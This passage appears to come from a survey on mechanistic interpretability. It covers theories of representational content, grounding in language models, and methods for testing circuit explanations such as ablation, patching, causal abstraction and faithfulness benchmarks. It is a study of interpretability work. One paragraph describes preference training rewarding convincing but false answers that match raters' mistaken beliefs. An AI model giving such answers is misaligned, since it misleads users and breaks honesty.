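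The historical and causal-role accounts also disagree about errors. Suppose a memory fault sets the second unit to 1 on the input (0, 1), so that the output is 1 - 2·1 = -1. On a historical account, the trained copy's unit has misrepresented its input, whereas the chance copy's unit just has an unusual value. On the causal-role account, both units have failed to make their usual contribution to computing exclusive-or, but this counts as a failure only because we chose exclusive-or as the capacity to explain. If we were instead explaining how the faulty machine produces -1, the fault would be part of the mechanism.

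The accounts largely agree about the circuits, because the two copies have the same weights. They diverge only if the explanation adds that the second unit is there *in order to* correct the count. On a historical account, that claim is true of the trained copy and false of the chance copy.

Shea's account counts learning as a source of content, so a living Swampman could acquire content as it learned. A network with fixed weights doesn't learn, but people might keep using it because it works. Harding observes that selection also operates on populations of models, since unsuccessful ones fall out of use. If that kind of selection is enough, the chance copy's second unit could begin to represent something months after the copy was created, even though its weights hadn't changed. The difference between chance and selection is also small in this example, because a program that discards its attempts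 until one computes exclusive-or is selecting for that result, while a program that succeeds on its first attempt isn't.

These consequences are odd, but someone who thinks a feature's content depends on its history can accept them. On this view, content helps explain why a network's success is not a coincidence. The trained copy computes exclusive-or because training corrected its mistakes, while the chance copy does so by luck. That difference is real, although it doesn't affect any forward pass.

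### The dog and the carpet

The accounts are harder to apply to a detector trained on misleading data. Suppose 1,000 of a classifier's training images show dogs, and in 300 of them the dog is lying on a carpet with a distinctive weave. The carpet never appears without a dog. After training, one unit fires on dogs, with or without the carpet. It also fires on the carpet alone, and the network then outputs "dog". Is the unit's response to the carpet alone an error?

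On the causal-role account, whether the response to the carpet is a failure depends on the capacity we are explaining. It is a failure if we want to know how the network recognises dogs in general, because it contributes to a wrong answer. But if we want to know how the network sorted its training images so well, the response was one of the things that helped.

A historical account should give an answer that doesn't depend on our interests, but the history is ambiguous because "dog" and "dog or carpet" apply to exactly the same training images. *Making AI Intelligible* describes Fodor's version of this objection, in which all flies, and only flies, are small, dark flying things. If an animal's ancestors survived by detecting flies, they also survived by detecting small, dark flying things, so the animal's history doesn't seem to determine which of the two it represents. PhilPapers' *Teleological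 accounts of mental content* calls this sort of indeterminacy the main objection to such theories.

Historical accounts can resolve it in at least two ways, which give opposite answers here. Millikan emphasises the "consumer" of a signal, meaning whatever uses it. The detector's signal feeds the answer "dog", and training rewarded that answer when it matched the labels of people who were looking for dogs. Those people wouldn't have labelled a picture of an empty carpet "dog", so the response is an error. Neander emphasises the "producer" more, meaning the part that generates the signal. On 300 images, responding to the weave helped the network reach the right answer, so gradient descent may have strengthened that response for this reason. In that case, the unit is doing what training selected it to do, even though the network's answer is wrong.

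The consumer-based answer is closer to what people usually mean by an error. But it depends on what the labellers would have done with an image they never saw. A complete training record of the images, labels and weight updates wouldn't contain that information, so it may not be enough without some knowledge of what the labels were meant to track.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* contrasts theories based on correlations in the environment where a system evolved or learned with theories based on correlations in its current environment. If a carpet shop that doesn't admit dogs installed the classifier, the unit's label would probably change to "carpet" under the second type of theory, even though the classifier's weights had stayed the same.

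Interventions can settle some of these questions. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 80% on the bare carpet, and setting the unit to zero lowers this to 10%, then the unit contributes to the wrong answer. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that a single effect like this may fit several accounts of a component's role, and recommends asking which later quantities should change and which shouldn't.

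In this case, it would help to know whether a later unit detects the carpet and cancels the response on other images, much as network B's second unit corrects the count. If so, "dog or carpet" is a good label for the detector, and its response to the carpet is an ordinary intermediate step. If nothing cancels the response, and later layers treat the activation the same way whatever caused it, "evidence for the answer 'dog'" is a better description.

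Neither result shows that the response is an error. Under Harding's test for misrepresentation, lowering the unit's activation should improve the output, but whether an output of 10% is better than one of 80% depends on the right answer for a bare carpet. No training image shows a bare carpet, so the researcher has to supply that answer. The researcher can then use the interventions to identify the unit that caused the mistake, which is most of what someone needs to know to repair the classifier.

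### Training as a link to the world

History matters more in the debate about whether language models represent anything outside language. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable, learns the statistical patterns in two castaways' messages, and starts answering them. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so its signal for "coconut" seems to mean nothing to it, and a model trained only on text appears to be in the same position.

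Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language models can achieve "referential grounding", which is whatever connects a representation to the thing it represents. They say an internal state must carry information about the world, and learning or evolution must have selected it for carrying that information. Text can provide the information indirectly because people write about the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

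Their main argument for selection concerns the stage when developers train a model on human preferences, after it has learned to predict text. Factual accuracy is often one of the criteria, so this training favours internal states that help the model give true answers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction can sometimes be enough. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small model, only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. It developed directions in its activations that encode whether each square is "mine", "yours" or empty. When researchers flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training selected these directions because tracking the board makes prediction easier. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, since most text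 isn't governed by rules as strict as a game's.

On this account, images and robot bodies provide grounding only with the right kind of training. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider CLIP a poor candidate for grounding. CLIP is the model that misclassified an apple because of a label stuck to it. The circuit explanation of that mistake still holds, because it requires only that some units respond to both images and text, whether or not those units refer to anything.

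Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects to the account itself, arguing that conditions such as selection history only add another concept *about* grounding, expressed in language, and that a concept about grounding isn't grounding. This seems too strong, since a theory of digestion can be true of stomachs without digesting anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately leave understanding aside. For interpretability, it may be enough that grounding would provide a standard by which a feature can be wrong.

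Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a later summary by Coelho Mollo and Millière, points out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. Defenders of the account must either find a relevant difference between these controllers and neural networks or accept that the controllers have representations too. Accepting this is less absurd than it sounds, because on this account having representations doesn't imply having a mind or understanding.

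The carpet problem is worse for language models trained on human ratings. Raters reward the answers they believe are true. These answers are true when the raters are right, but when raters make mistakes, training rewards answers that are convincing and false. The bare carpet never appeared in the classifier's training, but these mistakes do appear in the language model's training. Preference training may therefore have selected some states for tracking what raters believe, and a researcher who labels such a state "truth" would be wrong even on a historical account.

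Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that the contents of networks are partly "alien", meaning that they don't match human concepts. If so, a short English label might only approximate what a feature represents, however much researchers know about how the network was trained.

### Labels that can do without history

Many labels summarize what activates a feature and what the feature affects in the present network, so they don't depend on the network's history. "The name that is repeated" can mean that a feature is active when a name has already occurred in the text, and that later components use this to choose the next word. "Refusal" can mean that the model declines requests when the feature is strong and accepts more of them when it is removed. Both descriptions would be equally true of an identical network that arose by chance, but they must state which inputs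 they cover. On the classifier's training images, "dog" describes the detector as well as "dog or carpet" does, but the detector also responds to bare carpet, which only the longer label covers.

Claims about errors usually don't have to refer to a feature's history either, if they specify a task. For example, anyone can test whether a unit makes the network answer "dog" when people see no dog, and the result doesn't depend on what the unit is for.

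The claim that a feature is there to detect dogs depends on the feature's history, and so does the claim that its response is a malfunction regardless of which task we have in mind. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, history is also necessary for a feature to refer to something in the world rather than merely correlate with it. Someone who has only the weights can't verify these claims. They would also need to know how the network was trained and, in the case of the carpet, what the people who labelled the images were looking for.

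## How is an explanation tested on the network it describes?

Researchers test explanations of features and circuits by reading activations or by changing them. Some tests support much stronger conclusions than others. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu and colleagues compare interpretability with neuroscience and describe the gaps between common findings and the claims people base on them. A network can contain information that it doesn't use, and a component can affect the output without anyone knowing what it does.

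Some researchers argue that every result depends partly on how it was measured, and that the choice of what to study (a neuron, feature, attention head or circuit) is itself a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, scientists could still read task details from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron that was selective on its own.

### Reading information out

The weakest test is decoding. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations meet Harding's criterion of information, but not necessarily the criterion of use. Hu and colleagues mention language models that encode grammatical properties irrelevant to the task they were trained on. Similarly, scientists can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual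 system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how people categorise the object.

Network B has the same problem on a small scale. Its first hidden unit has the value 2 only when both inputs are on, so a probe that checks whether the unit exceeds 1.5 detects that case perfectly. But the network's correction for that case comes from the second unit. If we ablate the second unit, the probe still succeeds on (1, 1), but the network gets the answer wrong.

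### Changing a component

Ablation shows whether the output depends on a component, at least for the inputs tested. Hu and colleagues call this dependence causal relevance and distinguish it from a causal role, which is what the component contributes to the computation. In zebra finches, for example, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions that receive signals from the silenced region, so the disruption doesn't show that the silenced region produces the song.

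The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the removed activation. Setting network B's second unit to zero changes the output on only one of the four binary inputs. Setting it to its average over those inputs, 0.25, makes all four outputs wrong, lowering the first three by 0.5 and changing the last from 0 to 1.5. Both results are valid. They differ because the unit is normally zero on three of the inputs but never 0.25.

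Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input, which avoids values like 0.25. The researcher can also test a more specific claim by choosing an input that differs in one respect and predicting how the output should change. A variant called path patching changes only what one component sends to particular later components.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, often with adjustable strength, to push the output towards some behaviour. Success shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the network normally controls it that way. On the input (1, 0), adding 0.5 to network B's second unit changes the output from 1 to 0. This does not mean the unit represents "the answer is 0", because the unit is inactive on (0, 0), where the answer is also 0, and adding 0.5 there gives -1.

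Specific predictions about later quantities, like those in the carpet example, give better evidence of a role. Hu and colleagues recommend then testing how the roles depend on one another, which means studying a whole circuit.

### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to do this in a language model. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm can produce it: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

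Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Working backwards from the output by path patching, they found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes:

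- **Duplicate token heads** act at the second "John", attend to the first one and signal its position.
- **Previous token heads** copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
- **Induction heads** use that copied information to detect the repetition by a second route.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S is for "subject") carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name movers' attention to "John".
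- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- **Negative name mover heads** lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to limit the cost of confident mistakes.
- **Backup name mover heads** copy the name if the ordinary name movers are ablated.

Some of the evidence tests what a component does as well as whether it matters. Wang and colleagues suspected that the duplicate token and induction heads signal where the repeated name first occurred rather than which name it is. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the names differed but the positions were the same, it fell less than 8% as much.

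Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. Adding a sentence about Mary in the middle raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while adding one about John lowered it to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

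Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by ablating every attention head outside it. They replaced each head's output with its average on sentences of the same form containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but preserves the grammar. They left the MLP layers in place, so the circuit explains only the attention heads' contribution.

Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. C \ K means the circuit without some set of heads K. The three criteria are:

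- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) - F(C)| should be small, so the circuit alone performs about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) - F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage.
- **Minimality:** for every head in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing the head as well as K makes a large difference to F.

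Completeness matters because networks can contain redundant circuits. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either works. An explanation that mentions only one of them is perfectly faithful, since that circuit produces the right answer by itself, but it is incomplete. If that circuit is removed, nothing left in the explanation can produce the answer, yet the model still answers correctly using the other circuit.

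The circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, leaving a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit was weakest on completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or one whole class at a time, affected the circuit and the model similarly, but a search for the most damaging sets found some that produced a gap of 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret them.

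"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. This circuit was about as faithful as the full one, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. A good faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that an explanation includes everything relevant, even when the score is accurate.

### What the score depends on

There is also some doubt about what the 87% measures. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, 2024) list six choices a researcher makes when ablating part of a transformer, including which components to ablate, what to replace their activations with, and at which positions in the text. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

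They then retested the name circuit. Ablating connections between components rather than whole components gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with values from another sentence instead of averages, and when they ablated at every position in the text instead of only at some. A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does, so it isn't better than a score of 100%. It suggests that the ablation removed something that normally weakens this preference.

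The order of averaging also affects the score, which is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2 divided by 2.05, or 98%. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences first. Miller and colleagues found that scores for individual sentences varied widely, with some in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single sentences.

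Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, so these results don't show that the circuit is wrong. Replacing activations with averages from sentences of the same form preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Setting activations to zero destroys that information, so the circuit must also include the components that determine that the next word is a name.

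Miller and colleagues showed that the correct circuit depends on the kind of ablation used to define it. They studied small transformers whose weights a compiler had written from a known program. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The model needs this information, so zeroing the connection breaks the model, but patching in the value from another input changes nothing. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss parts of the correct circuits in these models. When the researchers defined the correct circuit by the same kind of ablation as the methods used, all three recovered it perfectly.

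A faithfulness score is therefore uninformative without a description of the ablation, the measure of performance and the inputs. Researchers should also report how much the score varies between inputs, since an average near 100% can hide individual scores far above and below it.

### When later components compensate

Backup heads can make ablation understate a component's importance. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Taken alone, this would suggest that the name movers hardly matter.

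Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that later parts of a model compensate for ablated heads on ordinary text, not only in sentences about names. They compared a head's direct effect, which is what it adds to the score of the correct next token, with the fall in that score when they ablated the head. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for 0.3. They measured this for individual heads in several families of models, using a million tokens for many of them, and found compensation for many heads in later layers. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

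Some self-repair results from how a transformer scales its residual stream, although the name suggests a mechanism for coping with damage. Before producing its output, the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream has a larger effect on the output. Rushing and Nanda attribute about 30% of self-repair to this scaling, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

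Another part of self-repair comes from components that normally cancel some of another component's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. For the name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads, which reduce the score less when the name movers are ablated.

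The backup heads are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggested that randomly switching off parts of the model during training had made it robust. Rushing and Nanda tentatively propose that several heads can do the same job, and that once one has done it, the signal that triggers the later ones is no longer present. The backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text even when nothing has been ablated, which fits this idea. However, induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to have such substitutes.

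Self-repair makes ablation a poor measure of how much a head contributes. It is less of a problem when searching for circuits, which only requires deciding whether a head matters. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate won't exclude them, although borderline heads may be misclassified. Self-repair also supports Saphra's worry that interventions can put a network in states that never occurred in training. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the final rescaling fixed, or using path patching.

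Combining ablations can show that components back each other up. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain area that mice use to plan movements, with one half on each side of the brain. When scientists briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the mouse had to move. Neither result alone would have shown that each half can restore the other. Similarly, the backup heads' role only became visible after researchers ablated the name movers.

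### Swapping one intermediate value

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard because it tests an explanation's steps as well as its list of parts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for calculating each from the others. An alignment matches each of the algorithm's variables to a group of activations and translates the activations' values into values of that variable. Some activations may correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

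The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening and translating can happen in either order:

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms, and ω translates the intervention. The equation must hold for every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm.

The usual way to test an explanation is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching applied to both the network and the algorithm that the explanation proposes. The researcher runs both on a base input, but sets one intermediate variable in the algorithm, and the corresponding activations in the network, to the values they have on a source input. If the explanation is right, the two outputs should still agree.

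Two candidate explanations of network B give the right answer on all four inputs. The first is "count minus twice AND", where AND is 1 if both inputs are on. The second is "first only, plus second only", which adds two terms, one that is 1 if only x1 is on and one that is 1 if only x2 is on. One test is to run the network on the base input (1, 0) and patch in the second hidden unit's value from the source input (1, 1).

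| | First variable, from base (1, 0) | Second variable, from source (1, 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network B | First unit = 1 | Second unit = 1 | 1 - 2·1 = **-1** |
| "Count minus twice AND" | Count = 1 | AND = 1 | 1 - 2·1 = **-1** |
| "First only, plus second only" | First only = 1 | Second only = 0 | 1 + 0 = **1** |

The network returns -1, as the first explanation predicts, so we can reject the second. If we instead align the second unit with "first only", the second explanation predicts 0, which is also wrong. The second explanation is correct for network A, though.

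No binary input gives both hidden units the value 1, and -1 is not a valid answer to exclusive-or. The test is therefore more demanding, because an explanation has to predict an error it could not have been fitted to.

Geiger and colleagues also use a graded measure, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of such swaps on which the outputs agree. Network B has 16 pairs of base and source inputs. When the second unit is swapped, "count minus twice AND" is right on all 16 pairs and "first only, plus second only" is right on 6. In 4 of those 6, the base and source are the same, so the swap changes nothing. On those 4 pairs, the measure is the same as ordinary accuracy, and both explanations score 100%.

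One example from Geiger and colleagues is a small network that receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, so each intermediate variable has 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs to test. A computer can check all of these, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for an exhaustive check. Millière and Buckner therefore describe interpretability research on large models as aiming for approximate causal abstraction.

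### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. The explanation "first only, plus second only" is behaviourally faithful to network B on the binary inputs but not explanatorily faithful, because no unit in B responds only to (1, 0).

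The 87% for the name circuit is a behavioural score, which shows that these heads are nearly enough to produce the preference for the right name. The score would be the same if Wang and colleagues had mislabelled every head. Their evidence for the labels comes from other experiments, such as the one on position signals. Interchange intervention accuracy also compares only outputs, but it does so after changing an intermediate step, so a wrong account of that step will usually lower the score. Competing explanations may still score well, particularly if the researcher can search for a favourable alignment.

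### Benchmarks with known answers

Methods for finding circuits can themselves be tested on a network whose circuit is already known. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to implement a known circuit for the name task and included it in their public benchmark, *MIB*, with four ordinary language models. The methods rank a model's connections by importance. On the known circuit, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it.

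For the other models nobody knows the right answer, so the benchmark relies on faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used this word for two aims, finding the parts that help a model do a task and finding all the parts that affect how it does the task. The negative name movers belong in a circuit only under the second aim. The benchmark therefore has a measure for each aim. The measure for the second, circuit-model distance, averages how far circuits of many sizes are from matching the model's behaviour, so zero is best.

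*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for several methods. The methods in this table are versions of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, for all connections at once.

| Method | Known circuit: ranking score (1 is best) | GPT-2 small, name task: distance (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
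| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Basic, with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Basic, with activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Gradients averaged over changes to the input | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Gradients averaged over changes to activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

All the methods do much better than chance, which is good evidence that they detect something real. But they rank differently in the two columns. The version with average activations is by far the worst of the four at matching GPT-2's behaviour and the second best at finding the known circuit. This suggests that a method can get a nearly perfect faithfulness score and still get a fair number of connections wrong. It doesn't prove that faithfulness is a bad guide, because the columns concern different models and there is only one known circuit. The problem Miller and colleagues found in compiled models may also contribute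 to this mismatch, since which connections count as correct can depend on the ablation.

One team in the shared task modified these methods by repeatedly resampling the examples and discarding connections whose estimated effect switched between helping and hurting. This reduced the distance on GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.02. But on multiple-choice questions with the larger model Llama-3.1 8B, the team's method had a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best older method.

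The benchmark also uses interchange interventions to test methods for finding variables. Mueller and colleagues found that the best method was distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the activations such that swapping the value along it between inputs has the effect the proposed algorithm predicts. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. The comparison somewhat favors distributed alignment search, because it is trained to find a specified variable, whereas sparse autoencoders are trained without one.

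Published circuits are less useful as known answers to test against now that AI systems do some of this research, because a system may remember a circuit instead of discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked about the name circuit, described its main types of head and listed individual heads by number. It also credited the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

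### Guarantees

Most of these tests use a sample of inputs or interventions. If 1,000 randomly chosen interchange interventions all agree with an explanation, the true rate of disagreement is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided the researcher fixed the number of trials in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies "anytime-valid" statistics to causal claims about networks. These statistics remain correct even if the researcher watches the results and stops at any point.

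Such a certificate covers only the kind of intervention the researcher sampled. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, they saw no sign of a serious gap in their circuit, and testing more random sets might have made them more confident. Only a deliberate search found the sets that exposed the gap.

A proof can cover every case, and a good explanation can make the proof short. Suppose we want to guarantee that network B's output stays between 0 and 1 for all inputs between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many such inputs, so we can't run them all. But according to the explanation, the output depends only on the sum s = x1 + x2, and the second unit is active only when s is above 1. That leaves two cases:

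- If s is at most 1, the output is s, which is between 0 and 1.
- If s is between 1 and 2, the output is s - 2(s - 1) = 2 - s, which is also between 0 and 1.

This works because the explanation is exact. If it left out some components, the proof would have to assume their worst possible effect, and the guarantee might become too weak to be useful. The name circuit leaves 13% of the average logit difference unexplained and does much worse on some sentences, so it would be a poor basis for a guarantee about every sentence.

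### Tracing circuits in large models

In large models, researchers increasingly look for circuits made of features rather than attention heads. Barez and colleagues describe Circuit Tracer, a 2025 method that first builds a replacement model by swapping the blocks of ordinary units for cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the method then calculates how strongly each active feature contributes to each later one and draws the result as a graph.

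Because the graph describes the replacement model, researchers need to test both whether the replacement behaves like the original model and whether changing a feature in the original has the effects that the graph predicts. Barez and colleagues warn that the transcoders only approximate the original computation, and that researchers have to prune or group a graph's many nodes before anyone can understand it.

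The method also holds attention patterns fixed while it calculates the connections, so the graph can show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. This would be a serious omission for the name task, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a model's behaviour. The remaining 20–40% isn't necessarily noise. They point out that components outside the circuit may handle edge cases or keep the computation robust, which is hard to notice in a score averaged over typical inputs. A circuit that explains 80% of how a model usually responds to a kind of request might therefore explain none of its behaviour on the rare request where it does something dangerous.

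## Can several explanations pass the same tests?

Swapping one activation was enough to reject the explanation "first only, plus second only" for network B, but more than one explanation can pass the same test. Another possible explanation is that network B checks whether at least one input is on (OR), checks whether both are on (AND), and answers yes if OR is true and AND is false. To align this with the network, we read the first hidden unit as "OR is true" when it is above 0.5, and the output as "yes" when it is above 0.5. Both this explanation and "count minus twice AND" then agree with the network on every interchange intervention, for either hidden unit.

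We can separate the two explanations by looking at the network's exact output. The swap described earlier made the network return -1, which the counting explanation predicts and the logical one doesn't. But researchers often record only a language model's most probable answer, which omits this kind of detail.

These two explanations are compatible, because "at least one input is on" is a coarser description of the count. Explanations that pass the same tests but contradict each other are a bigger problem. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if data could determine its value. If y = (a + b)·x, for example, measurements of x and y can identify the sum a + b, but not a or b separately. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out every other explanation, except perhaps a known set of equivalent ones.

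### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for a computer to search through the candidate explanations. They counted two explanations as incompatible if they explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail, but with different algorithms or with the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

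They searched in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they listed every subnetwork, ran each one on its own, and kept those that got every answer right. They then tried assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each unit in these circuits and kept the assignments that matched the units' activations. This search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

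In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues started from a logical formula for exclusive-or and looked for units that could represent its intermediate steps. They kept only alignments between steps and units that had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They tried just two formulas on this network and found 159 such alignments, including some for each formula.

They then repeated both searches on many networks with hidden layers of two to five units.

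| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of the first network | 45,543 | 159 |
| Median, layers of 2 units | 38 | 8 |
| Median, layers of 5 units | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of these networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first medians are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that included most of the network.

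When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell between one and four gates, with no clear change after that. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

It is hard to say what this implies for language models, which perform far more tasks but also have far more components. Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

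The totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. In one exclusive-or network, 4 of 56 formulas passed the interchange test. One was "not both, and at least one", and another was "not (both or neither)". These two use the same units and differ only in which values of a unit count as "yes", so they hardly seem to be rival accounts.

Some of the circuit interpretations also differ only in cases that no input produces. For instance, the output of network B could be "OR but not AND" or "exactly one of OR and AND", which disagree only when OR is false and AND is true. An intervention can produce this case. If we run the network on (0, 0) but set the second unit to its value from (1, 1), the output is -2, which we read as "no". The first interpretation predicts this result, while the second predicts "yes".

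So the circuit-first search found so many explanations partly because its test was weak. But the algorithm-first search used interventions and still left more than one alignment in nearly every network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that, in causal abstraction generally, even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't show where a network represents each variable.

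### Any algorithm in any network

An alignment needn't match variables to individual units. Since features can be spread over many units, researchers often apply a reversible map to a layer's activations first, usually a rotation. They swap one of the mapped values and then reverse the map to get back to ordinary activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if this map can be any reversible function at all. They proved that any algorithm for a task then passes the interchange test on any network, given five assumptions:

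- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, this works because the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can recover the input, run the algorithm on it, and store the algorithm's variables separately. After a swap, the map only has to find activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that these exist. The map itself can therefore perform all the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

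This result does not apply to networks A and B because each has the same hidden activations for two different inputs, which violates the second assumption. Large networks are less likely to be exceptions. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly gives different inputs different hidden activations, if we ignore rounding.

They also trained such maps. One experiment used the name task with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had a single intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. When the map was an eight-layer neural network, interchange intervention accuracy for the largest model was nearly perfect at every stage of training, and even before training, when the model couldn't do the task. When the map was a rotation, accuracy rose roughly in line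 with the model's ability at the task and was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

A second experiment used a small network that classifies whether two pairs of objects are alike. When the maps were rotations, accuracy for the algorithms that compare the objects in a pair fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stopped keeping those comparisons separate. With more complex maps, accuracy did not fall, and even an untrained network reached over 80%. However, accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for it, so the theorem is stronger than their practical results.

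An untrained model hasn't learned an algorithm for choosing names, so its high score must come largely from the map. Allowing complex maps therefore makes a high score weak evidence about the network, but researchers who allow only simple maps may miss variables that a network really does encode in a complicated way. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to trust the rotations here, since the scores follow the model's performance, though they admit that they can't justify this formally.

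### Restricting the map

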